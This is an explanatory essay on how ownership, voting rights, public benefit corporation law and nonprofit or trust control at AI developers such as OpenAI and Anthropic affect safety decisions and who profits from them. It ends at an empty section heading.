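# Ownership, Profit Sharing and Data Rights at AI Companies: Effects on Safety and on Who Gains

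## What owners, directors and employees of an AI company can decide

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX are among the best known, and they do similar work under very different ownership. A nonprofit appoints OpenAI's directors. At Anthropic, a trust and the seven founders share control. One founder dominates Meta and another dominates SpaceX, while Google DeepMind is part of Google. People argue about these arrangements because they want to know whether whoever has the final say will hold back a dangerous model when doing so costs money, and who gets the money the models earn. Understanding these questions requires a little company law, mostly that of Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated.

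A safety decision is a choice to test or monitor a model, or to delay, limit or stop its training or release, because of the harm the model could do. Most such choices are undramatic, such as testing for two more weeks.

People gain from an AI model in several ways. Investors receive dividends, or a higher price when they sell their shares. Staff receive salaries and often shares. Suppliers, especially the firms that rent out chips, collect their fees whether or not the developer makes a profit. Users get whatever a model is worth to them beyond its price, and the public can get money through taxes or through a charity that holds shares. Ownership percentages measure only part of these gains. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic and also rents it chips, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A charity's shares also don't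 provide money to the public until the charity distributes it. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit above OpenAI, held a stake worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and awarded about $41 million in grants that year, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

### Votes and money

A share usually gives its holder two kinds of rights. Control rights are powers to choose directors, vote on company matters or block decisions. Economic rights are claims on a company's profits and on the value of its shares. In the simplest company, every share carries one vote and an equal claim on the profits, so someone with 10% of the shares has 10% of both. A company can also separate control rights from economic rights.

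Larkspur AI, an invented company, has 100 million shares, all with the same claim on profits. The founder holds 10 million Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Investors and staff hold the other 90 million, which are Class A shares with one vote each. The founder therefore has 10% of the value but 100 million of the 190 million votes, or about 53%. The founder would receive $100 million of a $1 billion payout but would choose every director up for election.

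If high-vote shares carry *k* votes each, other shares carry one, and the high-vote shares make up a fraction *v* of all shares, their holder has *kv* / (*kv* + 1 − *v*) of the votes. This is a majority once *v* exceeds 1 / (*k* + 1). With ten votes a share, the threshold is one eleventh, so Larkspur's founder could sell down to a little over 9% of the company and still outvote everybody else, if the shares sold turn into ordinary one-vote shares, as they commonly do.

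Now suppose the founder wants to hold a model back for six months, at a cost of $2 billion in company value. The founder loses $200 million, and the other holders lose $1.8 billion and don't have the votes to stop it. That helps if the founder is right about the danger. But having the deciding votes without most of the money at stake doesn't make a founder cautious. The same votes would let a founder in a hurry ignore shareholders who wanted to wait, and the founder would bear only a tenth of the company's losses if the model then did serious damage.

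Lawyers call stock like Larkspur's multi-class or dual-class shares, meaning shares of one company that carry different votes or different claims on profit. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Big investors have opposed the practice for years but keep buying the shares. Ritter also found that technology companies with dual-class shares outperformed similar stocks by roughly 19 percentage points in the three years after they listed, while those with a single class underperformed by 2.4 points. This may only mean that founders of very promising companies can obtain more votes, and it has no bearing on safety.

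A company can separate voting power from economic rights more fully than by giving some shares ten votes each. Anthropic's founders jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no economic rights, while Amazon and Google hold shares with full economic rights and almost no vote.

### Who decides to delay a release

Shareholders elect directors and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter, its founding legal document. They do not run the business or ordinarily vote on its products. The directors, acting together as the board, have legal authority over the business. They hire and fire the chief executive, approve the biggest deals, and can reserve any other decision for themselves. Executives make the remaining decisions, which are nearly all of them. Employees of a US company generally have no formal say as employees, though those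 who own voting shares can vote them. They do have knowledge of the models and the ability to quit.

A decision to delay a release normally starts with researchers rather than shareholders. The researchers test a model for dangerous abilities and report what they find to executives, who are also considering rivals' launch dates and computing costs. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive has chosen, then sets the date. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that there is a clear economic advantage to having the best model on the market for longer, but that more time for testing gives more confidence that a launch is safe.

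A board's own rules largely determine whether it hears about any of this beforehand. Directors can demand a vote before each major release, order a delay themselves, or replace the chief executive. At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit's board has standing power to halt a release. Elsewhere the board's strongest tool is dismissal, which is a clumsy way to settle a disagreement about a launch date. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 in a dispute that was not about a launch date, but pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff brought him back within five days. A board that cannot make a dismissal last will have trouble using the threat of one to delay a release.

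People who can only elect directors have even less direct control over releases. By the time they replace a board that released a model too early, the model has been out for months. They mostly influence who will make the next decision and whether current directors expect to keep their seats.

### What the law asks of directors

A fiduciary duty is the legal duty of directors or trustees to act for those they serve, or for a stated purpose. Directors' two main duties are care, which means informing themselves before they decide, and loyalty, which means not using the company to enrich themselves. They owe these duties to the corporation and its stockholders, not just to whoever put them on the board. Israel pointed out that the directors Anthropic's trust elects still owe duties to the stockholders.

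In an ordinary Delaware company, acting for the shareholders means making them money. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) write in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* that where safety and profit conflict, the norm is that shareholders' returns should come first. They add that courts leave managers a lot of room. Under the business judgment rule, judges will not normally second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, with adequate information and without a personal conflict of interest.

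That discretion is wide enough for most safety decisions. Directors who delay a model because it might help someone build a weapon can cite the commercial risks of lawsuits, lost customers and angry regulators, and a court would very probably leave their decision alone. The hard case is a board that openly accepts a permanent loss for its shareholders purely for the sake of strangers. This is probably rare, since catastrophes are usually bad for business too. Fear of shareholder lawsuits is therefore a weak explanation for haste at an ordinary company. McDonnell and Rozenshtein also mention pressures outside the law, which seem likely to matter more for a developer that must keep raising money.

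### The public benefit corporation

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a legal form that Delaware introduced in 2013. A PBC is a for-profit company that has shareholders, can pay them dividends and can list on a stock exchange, but its directors have different duties from those of an ordinary corporation. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions require them to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) gives the benefit in the company's charter as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

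The statute requires directors to balance three interests but does not rank them or set a minimum for any of them. Directors satisfy this duty if a decision is informed, disinterested, and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. A board can meet that standard by shelving a risky model, or by concluding from the same test results that the benefits outweigh the danger and releasing it. Owning company stock does not by itself count as a conflict of interest, so a director with a large shareholding can still be "disinterested" when weighing the share price against the public interest.

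Enforcement is weaker still. Directors owe no duty to the people affected or to the public, and those people cannot sue over how directors balance the interests involved. Only shareholders can, and only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares if that is less. At the price of Anthropic's November 2026 listing, 2% of its outstanding shares came to about $22 billion, whereas $2 million bought roughly 24,000 shares. A modest fund or a well-paid former employee can now meet that threshold. OpenAI was still private when it restructured in October 2025, so its shareholders needed the full 2%, then worth about $10 billion.

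A shareholder who meets the threshold can sue, but the court will apply the lenient test. Shareholders also usually gain when the company earns more. Some might still sue for more caution, out of conviction or because they fear a disaster that would wipe out their investment, but there appears to be no reported case of anyone winning a suit to protect a PBC's public mission. The remaining check is a report to shareholders, at least every two years, on the company's progress against objectives and standards that the board picks. The company does not have to publish the report or have it audited by an outsider unless its charter or bylaws require it.

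Israel called the form "a flexibility, not a mandate", which seems right. McDonnell and Rozenshtein are more critical and argue that a company can use the public interest as a pretext while pursuing profit. The flexibility helps in the hard case above, because PBC directors can say openly that they gave up money to protect the public and still be legally safe. A company can write stricter duties into its charter, and OpenAI accepted stricter terms on safety when it restructured. A company can also give up benefit status. xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded and that is now part of SpaceX, became a benefit corporation under Nevada's version of the law in April 2023 and ended that status in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. A year later, xAI's lawyers were still describing it in court as a benefit corporation.

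Three other things are easy to confuse with a PBC:

- A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not distribute profits to private individuals. Its board usually chooses its own successors, and state attorneys general oversee it. It cannot sell shares, a severe handicap when training models costs billions, but it can own shares in a for-profit company.
- A certified "B Corp" is a company that has earned a private label from B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses social and environmental practices. The label gives nobody a vote. A PBC doesn't need it.
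- A purpose trust is an arrangement in which trustees hold property for a stated purpose instead of for named people. The property can be a single share with the right to elect directors, as at Anthropic.

Public benefit corporation (PBC) status changes what directors may consider when making decisions. A nonprofit or trust that oversees a company can change who its directors are. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think the power to choose directors matters far more than PBC status because it determines who makes the decisions.

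### Who controls and who owns five developers

The OpenAI percentages in the table date from October 2025. The Foundation's percentage comes from OpenAI, and Microsoft's comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. The Anthropic figures for Amazon and Google come from Anthropic's final prospectus, as Lichtenberg reports them, and leave out shares that Amazon could still acquire by converting loans. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, five months before Anthropic did, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

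| Developer | Legal form | Who controls it | Who owns the economic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors | Microsoft about 27%; the Foundation about 26%, plus rights to more; staff and other investors |
| Anthropic | PBC, listed | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most directors; the founders, with 50.1% of votes on most other matters | Amazon 14.6% and Google 13.4%, both without votes; founders, staff, public shareholders and other investors |
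| Google DeepMind | Part of Google | Alphabet, Google's parent company | Alphabet's shareholders |
| Meta | Ordinary for-profit, listed | Mark Zuckerberg, through high-vote shares | Public shareholders, Zuckerberg and staff |
| SpaceX's AI business | Part of SpaceX, listed | Elon Musk, through high-vote shares | Musk, public shareholders, staff and earlier investors |

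## The argument that ownership affects safety decisions

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic worried that people chasing profit would take too many risks with AI, and they built companies in which somebody else could overrule the investors. Their reasoning is easier to check as a list of premises:

1. Some safety decisions cost the company money.
2. People who profit from the company tend to resist those costs.
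3. A legal structure can give the decision to people who do not profit, or change the duties of those who decide.
4. That power survives pressure when someone uses it.
5. Caution at one company lowers the total risk, and rivals do not cancel it out.

If all five premises hold, changing who owns and controls a frontier developer can make the public safer. If each premise is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about one in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). This calculation is crude because the premises are mostly matters of degree, but it explains how someone can find every premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

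### Premise 1: safety can cost money

Safety work often doesn't conflict with profit, or it pays for itself. A company whose model helps people commit crimes can expect lawsuits, and business customers avoid products they can't trust. In a survey of 820 decision-makers described in Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, 55% of organisations named reliability and hallucination (confident false answers) as their top challenge in adopting generative AI, and 53% pointed to privacy and security. But these are concerns about ordinary product quality, and they don't show whether anyone would pay extra for tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

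Caution can also help a company's reputation. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its Claude Mythos model to the public because it judged the risk too high. The company was then worth around $380 billion and was reportedly preparing to list. In *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, Nolan (2026) called the stance unusual but thought it could pay off in the long run. Anthropic listed in November at about $1.1 trillion, though many other events in those seven months could have affected its value.

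An unsafe decision can be the more profitable one when most of the harm would fall on outsiders. Suppose Larkspur AI, the invented company from the previous section, is worth $100 billion. Releasing its new model now would carry a 1% chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage and bankrupts the company. Waiting six months would remove that risk but cost the company $2 billion. The expected damage from releasing now is $10 billion, so the public does better if Larkspur waits, unless users would lose more than $8 billion from the delay. But shareholders can't lose more than the $100 billion the company is worth, so their expected loss from releasing now is only $1 billion. That is less than the $2 billion cost of waiting, so they do better if Larkspur releases now. The threat of lawsuits doesn't change this, because a bankrupt company can't pay.

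Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, finds the same gap in Anthropic's prospectus. About 30% of the filing concerns risk, but it treats catastrophes, lost jobs and rogue agents only as possible costs to Anthropic. Chakravorti keeps a register of 103 AI risks that records who has borne the harm. The people he says the prospectus leaves out include a Kenyan worker whose job labelling toxic content was traumatic. The omission is unsurprising because a prospectus exists to warn investors, but it shows whose losses shareholders have a reason to care about.

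Investors also seem to expect some cost. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some to discount its stock. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

The premise would look weak if developers' internal records showed that extra testing almost never delayed a launch or lost a sale. Records of executives overruling their testers to launch before a rival would support it.

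### Premise 2: people who profit resist the cost

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time. They imagine a "clean" company that most of its shareholders want to keep clean. A bidder offers a high price for the shares, planning to raise profits by making the company "dirty". Each shareholder has so few votes that refusing would change nothing, so even those who disapprove sell. Directors who see this coming make the company dirty themselves before anyone can bid. Many directors also believe, mistakenly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximise shareholder value.

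The usual remedies take power away from dispersed shareholders by giving a founder high-vote shares or setting up a board like a charity's. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic did this when they should have guarded against "superstakeholders", meaning staff and technology partners who own a stake in future profits and whom the company cannot do without. Shareholders who dislike a decision can sell or sue, but key engineers can walk out together and a cloud provider can withhold computing power. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

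Shares give engineers a reason to favor riskier decisions by their employer. Engineers paid only a salary have reason to prefer a stable employer, because they could lose their job if a gamble fails and would gain little if it succeeds. Engineers with shares could become rich if the gamble succeeds, and AI engineers have little fear of unemployment anyway. Start-ups pay in shares because they lack cash and banks won't lend to them. The sums can be large. A sale of staff shares in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

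Still, this premise describes only a tendency. Hart and Zingales think shareholders care about harm when they feel responsible for it, and someone with a decisive vote is much more likely to feel that way. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, make a similar point about Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, who once controlled the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's through high-vote shares. They had reason to support any cause that was worth more to them than their own share of the lost profit. A founder with as small a stake as Larkspur's can therefore choose a lot of caution, or a lot of haste, and bear little of the lost profit.

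A fair test would compare employees who do the same work but hold very different amounts of stock. The premise would gain support if the larger holders consistently argued for earlier launches. If both groups argued alike, pay would probably matter less than who chose to work at the company.

### Premise 3: the law can move the decision

On paper, this is the safest of the five. Anthropic describes the trustees who elect most of its directors as "financially disinterested", and OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues.

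However, removing a reason to rush doesn't by itself give people a reason to be careful. Fried and Reiter point out that a company can pay people for profit because it can measure profit, but it can't easily write a bonus for benefiting humanity. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers some ways to try, such as granting staff more shares if the company meets safety goals over, say, three years, and fewer if accidents happen. But safety measures are easy to manipulate, so whoever does the measuring would control everyone's pay. Some dangers may also surface long after the three years, and staff would not accept shares that took decades to arrive.

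A company could instead borrow the money and pay people in cash. Scholars have proposed bonds that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and low-interest loans that turn into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Either would make it expensive for the existing owners to let the company drift from its mission. But a developer that needs billions would have difficulty finding enough lenders willing to accept such terms.

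Duties can also change without a change in ownership. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose a law requiring AI start-ups to have a board safety committee. They also ask whether companies that write grand public aims into their structures risk neglecting ordinary good governance. A legal requirement would at least apply to rivals, unlike a trust at one company.

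An outsider would need to compare what executives proposed with what the disinterested directors decided to see whether the directors now make the decision. A board that approves every proposal hasn't necessarily failed, since executives may drop plans they expect it to refuse. But if the board approved everything for ten years, nobody could tell whether it had any power.

### Premise 4: the power survives its use

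Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard, make the most detailed case against this premise. They use the word "guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. They know of only three companies that have combined guardians with investors whose interests sharply conflict with the mission: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Unilever, the consumer goods group, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To close the deal, it accepted an eleven-seat board at the subsidiary, with two seats for its own people and nine for independent directors who would choose their successors. The independent directors had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever controlled finances and operations and appointed the chief executive. For about twenty years, the two sides settled their disputes in private. According to the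 directors, their objections in 2008 saved a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, from closure.

In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of its Israeli manufacturer, who also sold in territory that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and lawsuits followed in the US and Israel. In June 2022 Unilever settled with the manufacturer by giving it the permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories, so the directors' decision led to the sales they had tried to end becoming permanent. The directors sued Unilever twice. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business, and the new parent company imposed term limits that removed the board's chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign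 the parent company's code of conduct, and in early 2026 the former directors sought to challenge the changes in court.

Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the guardians hurt the investors and also achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They call the chance of a repeat "Ben & Jerry's risk". They think one has already happened at OpenAI, where the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned to run the company and some of the reportedly more safety-minded researchers eventually left. Guardians don't answer to investors and earn nothing for achieving the mission, so little stops them from starting a fight they will lose. Fried and Reiter suspect that the Ben & Jerry's directors either misjudged the limits of their power or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. In a fight at an AI company, the guardians' opponents would have the money, the chips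 and the loyalty of many of the staff.

The harm to Unilever's investors is less certain than the paper implies, and much less well documented than the failure of the mission. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it had also just published disappointing results, and the headline of the news report that Fried and Reiter cite blames rising commodity prices. Fried also discloses serving as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

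*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), an article in the Washington University Law Review, blames the parent company, whose power over a subsidiary with a different purpose was not adequately checked. On that reading, the mission needs stronger protection, whereas Fried and Reiter would let investors remove the mission's guardians. On either reading, the Ben & Jerry's case counts against the premise, because the directors' power didn't last. Companies such as Novo Nordisk have thrived for decades under foundations, but Fried and Reiter reply that those foundations need the profits and so seldom conflict with investors.

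Three companies are too few to establish a rule, as Fried and Reiter admit, and the twenty quiet years are evidence too. The guardians apparently won a dispute about one factory and lost when the stakes were much larger. The most useful evidence at an AI company would therefore be an expensive decision, such as halting a launch over the objections of both investors and executives. The premise would look much stronger if the model were still unreleased and the directors still in their seats a year later, but another reversal within days would seriously weaken it.

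### Directors who answer to nobody

If the protection does hold, the public depends on the judgment of a few people whom nobody else can replace. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals" and expect them to err, either by giving in to commercial pressure or by doing something drastic and counterproductive. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that managers who don't fear shareholders may think further ahead, but warn that the same insulation makes it hard to correct a board that is self-dealing, incompetent or wrong about its mission.

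The accountability that exists can also work against safety. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of its stockholders can sue the trustees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that shareholders might sue trustees who harm the company, but presumably would not sue lax trustees who allow unsafe but profitable strategies.

Fried and Reiter favour letting a supermajority of shareholders remove the guardians, as Anthropic's arrangement did when they wrote. They concede that this makes guardians more likely to do too little. It also gives final control back to shareholders, whose motives created the worry. McDonnell and Rozenshtein would instead consider letting the government appoint one or a few directors or observers, or giving seats to AI safety organisations. That seems to fit the problem better because it adds oversight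 by people who don't stand to gain from a higher share price, though government appointees would bring political pressures.

### Premise 5: rivals do not cancel the caution

The racing objection is that one company's caution only shifts business to careless companies. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that it does no good for OpenAI or Anthropic to go slowly if their peers do not, since a catastrophe at any one company would harm everyone. Fried and Reiter expect "unguarded" firms to quickly take up any profitable work that guarded firms give up.

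This objection has two versions, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If one developer halves its own risk, the total falls to 8.7%, so one company's caution helps only modestly even if its rivals don't react. But rivals may use the customers and engineers they gain to move faster. If that raised the risk at each of the other four from 2% to just 2.25%, it would cancel the improvement.

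Anthropic's conduct suggests that its leaders take this seriously. It used to pause work on models it could class as dangerous, but in February 2026 it said it would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fried and Reiter cite. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but wants other measures to slow frontier development to apply across the industry. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails.

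The main reply is that a leading developer can influence the others. It can show that a safeguard is practical, which makes it easier for customers to demand and for legislators to require. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that governments could also reward stronger governance with lighter regulation or public contracts. At the extreme, a government could allow only companies with such governance to develop AI, which would remove less careful rivals at home but not abroad.

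This reply has two weaknesses. A company must stay near the front to have such influence, so the argument for leading by example can become an argument for racing. The influence may also weaken regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) contends that companies can use protective technologies to steer regulation towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. McDonnell and Rozenshtein are fairly sympathetic to these structures, but think the greatest risk may be that the structures lull regulators into doing less.

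Researchers could test the premise by looking at what competitors do in the months after one developer delays a model or adopts a costly safeguard. If competitors did the same, or a law made the safeguard compulsory, that would support the premise. If they instead hired the cautious company's engineers, took its customers and launched their own models sooner, the racing objection would be right.

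## Control by a nonprofit: OpenAI

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, so at first it had no shareholders to object to caution. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise the money it needed to pursue this mission. The nonprofit managed that arm directly, and investors accepted a cap on their returns.

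In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, and the nonprofit would pay for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. State attorneys general supervise charities, and two of them were already looking into OpenAI's plans: Kathy Jennings in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta in California, where it operates. Jennings's office legally represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control. In a letter to Bonta's office that month, OpenAI (2025) said it had met its legal obligations and would continue to. It completed the revised restructuring on October 28, 2025.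 The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, compares the old structure, the plan and the outcome:

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
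| What the nonprofit controls | Management of the for-profit arm | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Appointment of directors; approval of safety and security actions |
| Who governs AGI once it exists | The nonprofit | Not the nonprofit | Not the nonprofit, apart from the powers above |
| What attorneys general can oversee | The whole business, through the nonprofit | Almost nothing | The nonprofit's remaining powers and the conditions of the deal |

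The coalition called the result a substantial improvement on the plan but a significant downgrade from the old structure. The loss in the third row is probably the largest. Under that structure, OpenAI could have built AGI and decided not to sell it, because even Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI.

### How the Foundation controls the company

Most of the terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated the day before the restructuring closed. The Foundation holds the PBC's Class N stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. This power doesn't depend on the size of the Foundation's stake in the company, which was about 26% at the restructuring.

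The Foundation can also remove directors. Shareholders can do so by a two-thirds vote, but those other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation's 26% counts in that vote, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to agree to remove a director without the Foundation's support. They could then remove three of the present nine directors in a year, but the Foundation would choose the replacements, so investors can't take over the board this way. They could still threaten to remove a director who kept blocking profitable launches.

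Class N stock also carries vetoes. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets, create most other kinds of stock that vote on directors, or amend its charter in ways that weaken Class N.

The charter also requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests. Larkspur AI, the invented company, would lose $2 billion by holding back a risky model for six months. If it were an ordinary PBC, its directors could lawfully release the model or wait. Under OpenAI's rule, they would have to ignore the $2 billion and compare the danger with what users would lose from the delay.

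This rule doesn't guarantee a cautious decision. A director may believe that humanity benefits from getting a model quickly, or that OpenAI can serve its mission only by staying ahead. The rule also covers only "safety and security issues", and OpenAI has not published its interpretation of that phrase. A decision to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon surely counts, but a military contract or a campaign against a safety bill might not.

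The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's board whose remit covers the development and deployment of models. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC is meant to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. The committee's chair cannot be a PBC director but can attend every PBC board meeting and see the same information as the directors. The chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University.

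On paper, the committee's power to delay a single model is a better tool than dismissing the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did in November 2023. It gives the committee less reason to start a fight that it could lose within days. However, the contract and the September 2024 board resolution that define the committee's powers are not public, so outsiders can't tell what happens when executives and the committee disagree about whether something is a safety matter.

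The Foundation has a financial interest too. Besides its existing shares, it has a right to more if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or just under 17% a year. Not For Private Gain warns that this could make the committee favour speed. The mission-only rule forbids the committee from considering the money, and its members wouldn't receive any of it. But a charity's directors could easily persuade themselves that more money for curing diseases is part of the mission.

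### What the attorneys general can enforce

Delaware's PBC law leaves enforcement to shareholders, but the 2025 conditions add two state officials who don't own shares. The California Attorney General obtained these commitments, among others, and Delaware's list is similar:

- Most PBC directors will be independent of management.
- Within a year, at least one Foundation director besides Kolter will stay off the PBC's board.
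- The PBC will publish reports at least annually on its progress toward the mission.
- Senior PBC staff will be available to meet the attorney general's office quarterly, and Foundation directors twice a year.
- The Foundation will give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a material cut in Class N rights.

Neither side can end the California agreement alone, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute about it. The attorneys general can also act against Foundation directors who breach their duties. According to Not For Private Gain, they could in principle intervene if the SSC allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. That would be hard to prove. The notice period only gives the attorneys general advance warning, so one who objected would have to persuade the Foundation or go to court.

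One condition requires the PBC to publish the OpenAI Charter, an older statement of principles. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project with good values that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. This promise bears on the racing objection, that a company's caution merely hands business to its rivals. But OpenAI has not put the promise into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, which the coalition thinks would be necessary to make it binding, and has said little about how it would decide whether a rival qualified.

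### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to remove Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive and to undo the company's conversion to a for-profit business. Bonta's office declined to join the suit because it did not see how it served the public interest, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). A federal jury found in May 2026 that Musk had filed too late, and the judge dismissed the case, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

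OpenAI won because the claims were brought too late. The verdict didn't settle whether OpenAI broke promises to its early donors, whether the conversion was a proper use of a charity's assets, or whether the Foundation supervises the PBC as it should. The testimony OpenAI's directors gave under oath was more useful than the verdict.

### Two delays and a shortage of staff

Kolter testified that the SSC had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee's questions or requests for more data had delayed a model before its final review, and that the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), reviewing OpenAI's first ten months under the new structure, called this encouraging but noted that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted.

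The testimony is the best evidence that the committee does more than approve what it is shown, but it is weaker evidence that the committee would win a serious dispute. The lack of pushback suggests that neither delay cost enough for executives or investors to fight it. It could also mean that executives accept the committee's authority, in which case the structure is working well. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how long the delays lasted and what they cost.

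The committee's members are part-time directors. As of September 2026, the coalition could find no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March, mainly for grants and general operations, and had no chief executive. Asked about safety researchers, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". The Foundation needs people who can read test results and notice what is missing, even if it doesn't need safety researchers.

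The 2025 conditions require the PBC to give the Foundation whatever staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. A shortage is therefore hard to blame on the PBC, and if the SSC has no staff, the Foundation's board has probably not insisted on any. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website that grades the company on the conditions, claims that they require the Foundation to staff the SSC properly, but the text is less specific than that.

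### The same people on both boards

All nine members of the PBC's board also sit on the Foundation's board, which has eleven directors. These nine can outvote the other two on any matter, including whether to replace the PBC's directors, which is a decision about their own seats. The conditions require annual training for directors with two sets of duties, but it is difficult to see how training could help them supervise themselves.

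The case for nonprofit control rests on giving safety decisions to people who don't profit from them, but several of OpenAI's directors may gain when the company grows quickly. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors then in office with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run financial companies that are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* also cites a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, signed about two months after the restructuring, when Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, personally held Cerebras shares. None of this shows that a director put money ahead of safety.

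On September 9, 2026, seven weeks before the deadline for a second director outside the PBC, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its own board but not the PBC's. Christiano is a well-known AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI. Delaware's condition required two directors outside the PBC, and the appointment clearly satisfies it. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", which could mean that someone already on both boards had to leave the PBC's. Even the critical *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement. But adding a new director left nine people on both boards, whereas moving an existing one off the PBC's board would have left eight. The appointment does give Kolter a colleague with relevant expertise and no duties to the PBC's shareholders.

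### The Hugging Face incident

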